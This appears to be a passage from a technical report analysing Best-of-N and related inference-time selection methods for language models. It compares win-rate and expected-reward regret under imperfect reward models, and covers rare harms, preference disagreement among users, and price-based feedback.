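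Suppose the reference model writes responses in A with probability 0.001 and the comparator does so ten times as often, with probability 0.010. The method returns a response in A with probability at most 0.002, so its win-rate regret is at least ½ × (0.010 − 0.002), or 0.004. A single random sample has a regret of 0.0045, so the method can reduce regret by at most 0.0005 compared with not selecting at all.

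Sriraman and Block's result is therefore about worst cases. No method can have a much better guarantee than a well-tuned Best-of-N if the guarantee depends only on ε_pw and the E_M-divergence, but another method may still do better on a particular problem, or on all problems of some narrower kind. A guarantee several times better would also be consistent with the theorem, because the upper bound exceeds the lower one by constants and a factor of ln(1/ε_pw), which is 6.9 at a pairwise error of 0.001.

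### Ties undo the guarantee for right-or-wrong tasks

When the true reward is binary, win-rate regret is half the difference in success rates. The bound may not apply as well to such tasks. Sriraman and Block state that for binary rewards it recovers the earlier result of Huang and colleagues, but that requires the reward model to be binary too, and reward models usually return real numbers.

Suppose the reference model is right with probability p, and the reward model ranks every correct response above every wrong one but never gives two responses the same score. Best-of-N then returns a correct response whenever there is one in the batch. Yet whenever two responses are both right or both wrong, the true reward has a tie and the reward model does not, which counts as half an error. The pairwise error is therefore

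ε_pw = ½ [ p² + (1 − p)² ]

This has a minimum of ¼ for any reward model without ties on a binary task, because wrongly ordered pairs only add to it.

On the maths question, where p = 0.4, a flawless ranking has a pairwise error of 0.26. A reward model that gives every response the same score makes half an error only when exactly one of the two responses is right, so its pairwise error is p(1 − p), or 0.24. By this measure, the flawless ranking is slightly worse than a constant score, which carries no information. The difference is much larger on harder problems. With p = 0.02, the flawless ranking has a pairwise error of 0.48 and the constant score has one of 0.02.

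The faulty scorer had a pairwise error of 0.0014 because it gave every correct response exactly 0.9 and every ordinary error 0. If those scores varied even slightly from one response to the next, its pairwise error would rise to 0.26. Best-of-N would still return correct responses and polished errors at the same rates as before, but the bound would rise from 0.024 to more than 1.

Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 restores the guarantee. If rounding gives the wrong score to a fraction b of the reference model's responses, the pairwise error of the rounded scores is at most b, and b is at most four times the squared error of the original scores. A squared error of 0.0001 therefore guarantees a pairwise error of at most 0.0004. After rounding, Best-of-N picks at random among the responses scored 1. On the maths question, it would return a polished error about once in 400 times however large N became,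 compared with 63% of the time at N = 1,000 without rounding.

However, rounding at ½ makes sense only if the scores are something like probabilities of being correct. If the scores are multiplied by 10, the cut-off has to be multiplied by 10 too. With rounding, the error therefore depends on the scale of the scores, which pairwise error was meant to avoid.

Coarse grades cause the same problem. The pairwise error of a reward model without ties is at least half the probability that two reference responses have the same true reward. With five equally common grades, this lower bound is 0.1. Getting below the 0.014 needed in the earlier example would require at least 37 equally common grades.

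### Returning a random response from the best fraction

A developer using Best-of-N has to stop at the right N. Sriraman and Block propose a variant for which extra samples do not weaken the guarantee. It starts from the policy that maximises

(mean reward-model score) − R_max × (E_M-divergence from the reference model)

where R_max is the highest possible score. The penalty is so steep that no gain in score is worth exceeding M times the reference probability of any response. The best policy under that cap gives the highest-scoring responses exactly M times their reference probability until no probability is left. In other words, it is the reference model restricted to the top 1/M of its responses by score.

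Top-fraction selection approximates this policy by drawing N responses, keeping the N/M with the highest scores (rounded up) and returning one of them at random. Up to constants, its regret is at most

E_M + M·ε_pw + 1/N

The regret from reward-model errors now depends on M rather than N, because this procedure gives no response more than M times its reference probability, however many samples it draws. With M = 10, E_M = 0 and a pairwise error of 0.001, the proof gives a regret bound of 0.045 at N = 39 and 0.021 at N = 1,000.

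With the original faulty scorer and a very large N, the method has the following results on the maths question.

| M | Share of responses kept | Correct | Polished error | Other error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 80% | 0.2% | 19.8% |
| 2.5 | 40% | 99.75% | 0.25% | 0% |
| 10 | 10% | 99% | 1% | 0% |
| 100 | 1% | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Any M from 2.5 to 10 works very well, but M = 1,000 returns only wrong answers that look polished. Because someone has to choose M, Sriraman and Block expect Best-of-N to remain the dominant method where nobody needs protection at large N.

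Strictly speaking, only the guarantee improves steadily with N. If k is the number of responses kept, the win rate against the reference model, according to the reward model's ranking, is exactly

1 − (k + 1) / (2(N + 1))

For M = 10, the win rate is 0.909 at N = 10, where k is 1. At N = 11, the procedure keeps two responses and the win rate falls to 0.875. Increasing N in multiples of M avoids these dips.

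The protection also limits the win rate when the reward model is good. With a perfect reward model and M = 10, the variant's win rate levels off at 0.95, while Best-of-40 already reaches 0.976. Sriraman and Block acknowledge that their variant may be too conservative in practice.

### InferenceTimePessimism on an ordering problem

Huang and colleagues' cautious method, InferenceTimePessimism, also has a guarantee that does not weaken as N grows. But Sriraman and Block prove that its win-rate regret can exceed that of top-fraction selection by any factor, even with the best choice of its parameter β. They compare the policies that the two methods approximate with unlimited samples.

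Their proof uses three kinds of response. The following numbers fit their construction.

| | Ordinary | Best | Decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the reference model | 0.9 | 0.0975 | 0.0025 |
| True reward | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward-model score | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |

The pairwise error is only 0.005, since the reward model is wrong only about the decoys. Top-fraction selection with M = 10 keeps the best responses and the decoys, and returns a decoy 2.5% of the time. InferenceTimePessimism weights responses by how far their scores exceed a threshold, so it gives much more weight to the decoys, which score much higher. At its best β, it returns a decoy 9.3% of the time. Against a comparator that always gives a best response, the win-rate regret is 0.024 for top-fraction selection and 0.088 for InferenceTimePessimism.

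The example is valid, but it shows a weakness outside the conditions for which Huang and colleagues designed their method. The squared error is 0.28, which is very large for rewards between 0 and 1, so their guarantee does not apply. The difference also comes mainly from the spacing of the scores. Replacing each score with its rank among the reference model's responses before applying InferenceTimePessimism lowers the regret at the best β to 0.026, almost the same as for top-fraction selection. A method that depends on the size of the scores is therefore unsuitable when only their order is trusted, unless they are first converted to ranks.

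### A different opponent

So far the opponent has been the reference model. An opponent q may be more likely to write the very responses that the reward model misjudges. If q gives no response more than L times its reference probability, disagreements between r̂ and r\* are at most L times as common in games against q, and the bound for Best-of-N becomes

regret ≤ E_M + L·(M + N)·ε_pw + ½e^(−N/M)

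With M = 10, E_M = 0, a pairwise error of 0.001 and L = 10, the lowest value of the bound rises from 0.06 to 0.36, and the N that achieves it falls from 39 to 16. The recommended number of samples therefore depends on the opponent, although Best-of-N does not use the opponent. If q can produce responses that have zero probability under the reference model, no finite L exists and the theorem does not apply.

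For top-fraction selection, the sampling term also grows from 1/N to √(M/N). With M = 10, reducing this term to 0.01 takes 100,000 samples instead of 100. The term is larger because a finite batch only approximates the score at which the top fraction begins. If most of the opponent's responses are close in quality to that cut-off, a small shift in it can change the outcome of many comparisons. Sriraman and Block do not prove that the slower rate is unavoidable, and they leave open whether the factor L is necessary.

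### Experiments and later work

Sriraman and Block's paper, published at the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory, contains no experiments. For empirical support, it relies on their reading of the experiments by Huang and colleagues, in which a well-tuned Best-of-N mostly won. But the main tasks in those experiments had right-or-wrong answers, and on such tasks a reward model that does not produce ties has a pairwise error of at least ¼. The win-rate theorem therefore cannot explain those results. The previous section's bound on the failure rate, which uses squared error, explains them better.

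A simulation by Schweisthal and colleagues offers evidence on the value of tuning N, though it measures mean reward rather than win rate. It varied the error in the scores while keeping the true reward fixed. Best-of-N without tuning was optimal as long as the scores agreed well enough with the true reward, but its performance collapsed as soon as the scores became exploitable. The rules that chose N using estimates from logged data did at least as well on average as a single sample at every level of error. This supports the requirement in both theoretical papers that Best-of-N be "properly tuned".

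Later theoretical papers use different measures. *Best-of-Tails*, by Hsu and colleagues, appeared in the same month as Sriraman and Block's paper and kept expected-reward regret. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* does without a true reward and measures a preference model's error by the squared gap between its predicted winning probabilities and the true ones. This treats near-ties more sensibly than pairwise error does. If judges prefer a response 51% of the time and the model predicts 49%, the gap is only 0.02 before squaring, whereas two reward functions that picked opposite winners would incur a full pairwise error.

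But its bound on the duality gap is hard to use because it grows in proportion to the largest average coverage that any policy could have. That coverage is 1 divided by the probability of the reference model's rarest response, which is extremely large for long texts. The paper also proves that no method can avoid this dependence in the worst case. In experiments on three preference datasets, its two methods clearly beat the reference model, and on a summarisation dataset they matched the win rate of a fine-tuned model. As with Best-of-N, these results are far better than one would expect from the worst-case theory.

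Another objection is that all these guarantees assume a reward or preference model of known quality. In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) ask when a good selector can be learned from data. They consider binary rewards and assume that, on essentially every prompt, the reference model is right with at least some fixed probability γ. Each training prompt comes with several responses, labelled right or wrong. The learner has to pick a correct response from a new batch with high probability. If γ is 0.1, a batch of about 46 responses contains a correct one 99% of the time, so the remaining problem is to recognise it.

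Hanneke and colleagues prove that this is possible exactly when a quantity they call the alignment dimension is finite. For d pairs of responses, each pair answering one prompt, there are 2^d ways to label one response in each pair right and the other wrong. If every labeling agrees with some reward function that the learner considers possible, the learner cannot infer which response is right in one pair from the labels of the others. The alignment dimension is the largest d for which such a set of pairs exists. With 1,000 possible reward functions, it is at most 9, because ten pairs would require 1,024 functions.

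The method learns to compare two responses and then runs a tournament among the candidates. The alignment dimension depends only on pairs in which one response is right and the other wrong. It excludes pairs that are both right or both wrong, which make pairwise error misleading on binary tasks. The theorem is only a first step because it assumes that the true reward is in the learner's function class and that the labels contain no mistakes.

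## When low regret hides a bad policy

Rare, valuable responses barely affect a win rate, as the rare-favourites comparator showed. Sriraman and Block say this is why Best-of-N can be optimal by win-rate regret but not by expected-reward regret. A low win-rate regret can therefore badly mislead someone who cares about those responses. It can also hide a few very harmful responses.

### Rare excellence

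Suppose the tenant has pasted in the lease, and one in a hundred of the reference model's replies points out a clause that lets the tenant leave early without paying. Those replies have true rewards just below 1, and all the others are polite letters with true rewards just above 0. No two rewards are equal, so a noise-free judge can rank all the replies. The reward model also ranks them correctly, except that it puts the best 2% in random order.

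The reward model can be wrong only when both replies in a pair come from the best 2%, and then it is wrong half the time. Its pairwise error is ½ × 0.02², or 0.0002, far lower than the error of any real reward model reported in the previous section. The comparator draws at random from the truly best 1% of replies, and the candidate draws from the 2% with the highest scores.

| | Win rate against the reference model | Mean true reward |
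|---|---|---|
| Comparator | 0.995 | about 1 |
| Candidate | 0.990 | about 0.5 |
| Regret | 0.005 | about 0.5 |

Half the candidate's replies leave out the clause. More samples don't help, because Best-of-N with a very large N also returns a random reply from the best 2%.

The win-rate regret is tiny because the letters that the candidate wrongly returns still beat 98% of the reference model's replies, though only barely. If the judge treated all the letters as equally good, the regret would be 0.25, half the difference in success rates. With a noisy judge who follows the Bradley–Terry model, it would be 0.12. The win rate is most misleading here when the judge is most discerning, because that judge counts every trivial improvement as a full win.

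The mismatch grows as excellent replies become rarer. If one reply in a thousand mentions the clause and the reward model ranks the best two in every thousand in random order, the pairwise error is 0.000002 and the win-rate regret is 0.0005, but the expected-reward regret is still about 0.5.

The problem does show up in the theory for expected reward, where the guarantee becomes useless. If the scores are on the same scale as the true rewards, shuffling the best 2% produces a squared error ε² of 0.01. The comparator's average coverage C is 100, so √(C·ε²) is 1, which is as large as the whole range of rewards between 0 and 1.

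### Rare harm

Suppose a comparator has a win rate of 0.90, and a candidate behaves the same way except that one reply in a hundred is disastrous. Such a reply might lead the tenant to lose their home. A disastrous reply loses every comparison, so the candidate's win rate is 0.99 × 0.90, or 0.891, and its win-rate regret is 0.009. If a disaster is 1,000 units worse than an ordinary reply, the expected-reward regret is about 10. If it is a million units worse, the expected-reward regret is about 10,000, but the win-rate regret is still 0.009 because a loss counts the same however bad the reply is.

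A slight improvement in the other replies can hide the disasters. If the candidate's other replies win 91% of their games instead of 90%, its win rate is 0.901 and its regret is −0.001, so a developer who chooses by win rate would replace the comparator with the candidate. Comparing the original candidate directly with the comparator doesn't reveal the problem either, since the candidate wins 49.5% of those games.

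### What Proposition 3 proves

Sriraman and Block prove in Proposition 3 that a small pairwise error and a small E_M-divergence do not limit expected-reward regret. The following numbers fit their construction with M = 10.

The reward model gives the highest possible score to a tenth of the reference model's responses and 0 to the rest. A selection method therefore cannot tell from the scores which responses in the top tenth are better. An adversary who knows how the method chooses finds the 1% of the top tenth that the method returns most often, which is 0.1% of all responses, and sets their true reward to 0. The other responses in the top tenth have a true reward of c, and all responses outside it have a true reward of 0. The comparator draws only from the responses with a true reward of c.

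The pairwise error is just under 0.001, and the E_M-divergence is 0.01. The method returns a worthless response at least 1% of the time, so its expected-reward regret is at least 0.01c. The adversary can make c arbitrarily large, so the regret has no upper bound.

This proof requires rewards with no upper limit. The regret it guarantees is only 1% of the reward at stake, so a sceptic could object that raising c merely changes the units. That objection doesn't apply to the lease example, where no reward exceeds 1 and the candidate loses half of what the comparator achieves.

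With rewards between 0 and 1, pairwise error does limit expected-reward regret, but much more weakly than it limits win-rate regret. Consider top-fraction selection with unlimited samples and a comparator that never exceeds M times the reference probability. Call a response good if its reward is above some level t. The selection can fall short of the comparator's share of good responses only if it keeps worse responses in place of good ones. If it does this with a share s of the reference model's responses, each wrongly kept response forms a wrongly ordered or tied pair with each good one left out. The pairwise error is then at least s², so s is at most √ε_pw, and the shortfall is at most M·s. Averaging over all levels t between 0 and 1 gives

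expected-reward regret ≤ M·√ε_pw

The corresponding limit on win-rate regret is 2M·ε_pw. With M = 10 and a pairwise error of 0.0001, the previous limit is 0.1 and the limit on win-rate regret is 0.002. For the lease example, where the comparator requires M = 100, they are 1.4 and 0.04, so only the limit on win-rate regret is informative.

### Should anyone optimise what the data leave out?

Zhang and Ranganath would object to the number 1,000 in the example of rare harm. Comparisons fix only the order of responses unless one assumes something about the judge's noise, so they give no basis for choosing 1,000 over 10. An evaluator who can pick any number can therefore determine the verdict. Sriraman and Block likewise call expected reward "a somewhat artificial construct" when nobody observes the reward. On this view, a developer who optimises magnitudes that are absent from the data is relying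 on an assumption about what they are.

Whitfill and Slocum assume the developer wants the model that is better overall. Their impossibility proof needs only two prompts and two models, each better on a different prompt. Two developers could agree on which response is better for each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. They would produce identical comparison data but want different models, so any method that uses only the comparisons must choose the wrong model for one of them.

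Such trade-offs are common in training. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation examples through a DPO training run and found that 27% ended with a higher loss than they started with, although the overall loss fell. Counting all wins equally doesn't avoid the problem, because it means assuming that every win is worth the same.

Low win-rate regret isn't necessarily good enough, even though the defenders of win rate are right about the data. If disasters matter, the evaluator needs evidence beyond comparisons to decide whether the candidate is acceptable.

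That evidence can be approximate. Suppose one in every hundred of the candidate's replies is a disaster and the other 99 are each one unit better than the comparator's. The comparator is then better overall if a disaster loses more than 99 units. Most people could decide whether losing a home is worse than 99 slightly clumsier letters without deciding whether it is 1,000 or a million times as bad as one.

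### When users disagree

So far, users have agreed about which response is better. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study how much average reward a method can lose when users disagree. Each user assigns every response a reward between 0 and 1 and chooses between two responses according to a Bradley–Terry model, with the reward gap multiplied by a constant k. (The paper calls this constant β, but this report already uses β for the strength of a penalty.) A larger k makes a user's choices more consistent. At k = 4.6, a user prefers a response worth 0 to one worth 1 only 1% of the time.

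The distortion of a method is the worst-case value, with unlimited comparisons, of

best achievable average reward / average reward of the method's policy

Distortion is a ratio, but it is easy to convert into regret, which is a difference. If the distortion is 2, the regret can be as much as half the best achievable average.

If all the comparisons came from one user, Bradley–Terry would recover that user's rewards and the distortion could be 1. When the users differ and each of them judges only one pair, Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

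(k/2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

if there are many possible responses. At k = 4.6 this is about 2.34. The following example, with k = 4.6, uses the idea of their proof.

| | Reward for 19% of users | Reward for 81% of users | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special reply | 1 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Every other reply | 0 | 0.1 | 0.08 |

The minority prefers the special reply to any other 99% of the time, while the majority prefers it 39% of the time. Over all users, every reply, including the special one, wins half its comparisons. Every policy therefore has a win rate of ½ against every opponent, and every win-rate regret is zero. But the special reply has 2.3 times the average reward of the others, and a method that uses only the pooled comparisons can find it only by luck.

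Asking each user for several comparisons could reveal the minority, because the same people would keep choosing the special reply. But Gölz and colleagues show that the limit still applies to any method that never gives more than an equal share of the probability to a response that loses to every other response. Most standard voting rules have this property.

### Win rate can still protect average reward

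Training towards a Nash policy, which Gölz and colleagues call Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the best possible distortion. The proof is short. A Nash policy wins at least half its games against every allowed policy, including the one with the highest average reward. The logistic curve is steepest at a gap of zero and then flattens, so for rewards between 0 and 1,

P(y preferred to y′) − ½ ≤ k·[ r(y)/4 − s·r(y′) ]

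where s = (½ − 1/(1 + e^k))/k. Draw y from the Nash policy and y′ from the policy with the highest average reward, and average over users and responses. The left-hand side is at least zero, so the best average reward is at most 1/(4s) times the Nash policy's. This factor equals the lower limit above.

At k = 4.6, a policy that wins half its games against the best policy therefore earns at least 43% of the best policy's average reward. Win rate gives some protection against low average reward if rewards are bounded, judges are noisy and the opponent is the best policy. This protection weakens as judges become more consistent and disappears when they make no errors.

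The usual training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a single Bradley–Terry reward to everyone's comparisons and trains a policy to maximise it. If there is no limit on how far the policy can move from the reference model, its distortion is at most the square of the formula above, or 5.5 at k = 4.6. If the policy has to stay close to the reference model, the distortion can grow exponentially with k. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis.

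An example with three replies and k = 4.6 shows what goes wrong.

| | Reward for 96% of users | Reward for 4% of users | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 0.22 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Reply B | 0 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Reply C | 1 | 0 | 0.96 |

Suppose 99% of the replies drawn for comparison are C, and the rest are split equally between A and B. B beats C 4.9% of the time, mostly because of the minority, while A beats C 4.6% of the time. Since nearly all the comparisons involve C, the fitted reward ranks B above A. Now suppose the reference model almost never writes C. A policy that must stay close to it can in effect choose only between A and B, so RLHF favours B, although A's average reward is five times as high.

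B wins slightly more often than A against the comparison pool, so its win-rate regret against A is slightly negative. But B wins only 30% of its games against A itself. Nash learning avoids the mistake of preferring B because it compares policies directly with one another, considering only those that stay close to the reference model.

The example depends on a large mismatch between the comparison pool and the reference model. Gölz and colleagues leave open how high RLHF's distortion can be when the pool and the model match, but they show that it has no upper limit if the two replies in a pair are not drawn independently.

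They apply the result to Chatbot Arena's Bradley–Terry ranking, and note that the site pairs new and highly ranked models more often than others. In the worst case, the site's top-ranked model could be much less useful to the average user than a lower-ranked one. The theorems show that this can happen but don't measure how often it does.

### Measuring the extremes separately

The simplest way to account for rare harm is to compute a second regret. Once someone has defined what counts as a harmful response, the evaluator subtracts the comparator's rate of harmful responses from the candidate's. In the example above, this harm regret is 0.01, however good the other replies are. The evaluator can then choose the policy with the lowest win-rate regret among those whose harm regret is below a fixed limit. The same approach works for excellent responses. If the evaluator counts how often each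 policy mentions the clause in the lease, the candidate's regret is 0.5.

Setting the limit still requires a judgement about how bad the harm is, though a cruder one than assigning it a numerical penalty. A yes-or-no label also counts a bad disaster and a catastrophic one equally, and a checker that misses the kind of harm the candidate causes will mislead the evaluator.

Rare harms also take many samples to detect. If an evaluator sees no harmful replies among n independent ones, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3/n. Ruling out a rate of 1% therefore takes about 300 harmless replies, and ruling out one in 10,000 takes about 30,000. If each harmful reply lowers the reward by 1,000 units, even a rate of one in 1,000 lowers the mean reward by one unit. The limit also applies only to the kind of prompts tested, so a test on ordinary requests may miss harm that occurs only on unusual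 ones.

Tail measures don't require a fixed definition of harm. With numerical rewards, an evaluator can compare the average reward of each policy's worst 1% of responses, which banks call expected shortfall. For the candidate with rare disasters, this average is about 1,000 units below the reward for an ordinary reply. But the worst 1% of a 500-prompt test is only five responses, so the estimate is very noisy.

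An evaluator who has only comparisons can count how many of a policy's responses rank below nearly everything the reference model writes. That count treats an embarrassing letter the same as one that makes the tenant lose their home. It also misses disasters that the reference model often produces, because those don't rank below its usual output. Reporting a single low percentile can miss rare disasters, since disasters in 0.9% of responses leave the first percentile unchanged.

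### Asking how much better a response is

The more ambitious remedy is to collect how strongly people prefer one response to another. Whitfill and Slocum prove that if people's stated prices accurately reflect value and cover every pair of responses, maximising the mean reward fitted to those prices always finds the most preferred model. They then tested whether real prices are accurate enough to help. Their method resembles DPO, but it fits the reward gap between two responses to the stated price, whereas DPO uses only which response won.

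In one experiment, annotators priced responses to three prompts and said which of two models, differing only on those prompts, they preferred overall. Over 401 cases, training on prices favoured the preferred model 90% of the time, compared with 83% for training only on which response won. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases, about one in eight. In those cases, prices led to the preferred model 92% of the time and winners 33%, so comparisons without magnitudes were usually wrong when the methods disagreed.

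In a larger simulation that used another reward model as the true reward, training on reward gaps gave a 50% higher mean reward than training on winners. Because the training data contained the exact gaps, this is better evidence that perfect magnitudes help than that prices do.

Whitfill and Slocum also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the real prices. The table gives the percentage of held-out pairs on which each version favoured the preferred response.

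| Pairs counted | Trained on winners | Trained on prices |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, equally weighted | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| All pairs, weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |

When every comparison counts equally, the two versions are almost indistinguishable. This hides that the version trained on prices does better on the comparisons annotators cared about most and worse on style. The gains are modest, though. On Arena-Hard, the win rate against GPT-4 rose only from 3.8% to 5.9%. That result is also weak evidence about magnitudes, because a win rate doesn't measure how much better one answer is than another.

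Prices are also flawed, because a rich person may offer more than a poor one for the same improvement. Whitfill and Slocum correct for this by dividing each annotator's prices by their standard deviation, which in effect assumes that everyone cares equally strongly overall. Star ratings are easier to collect, but a response rated 5 is not necessarily five times as good as one rated 1. Whitfill and Slocum suggest that later studies could give annotators a fixed budget to divide among improvements, or ask them to choose between lotteries. We would learn more about disasters from such trade-off questions than from prices for ordinary chat responses, which are rarely disastrous.

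Less demanding questions can also reveal more than a single comparison. With one comparison per annotator, a population indifferent between two replies looks the same as one evenly split between strong opposing preferences. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* reports that two comparisons per annotator can be enough to identify how preferences vary across the population in models where rewards depend linearly on known features of the responses. Asking annotators to pick the best of three responses can have a similar effect in another class of models.

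This would also help developers who do not want to maximise the average. A reply worth 2 to everyone has the same average reward as one worth 3 to half the users and 1 to the rest, but a developer may prefer the first because it is fairer. However, the results depend on assumptions about the structure of preferences that may not hold for real people. The same survey mentions response times as a free source of information about how strongly people prefer one reply, but people may answer slowly only because the replies are long.
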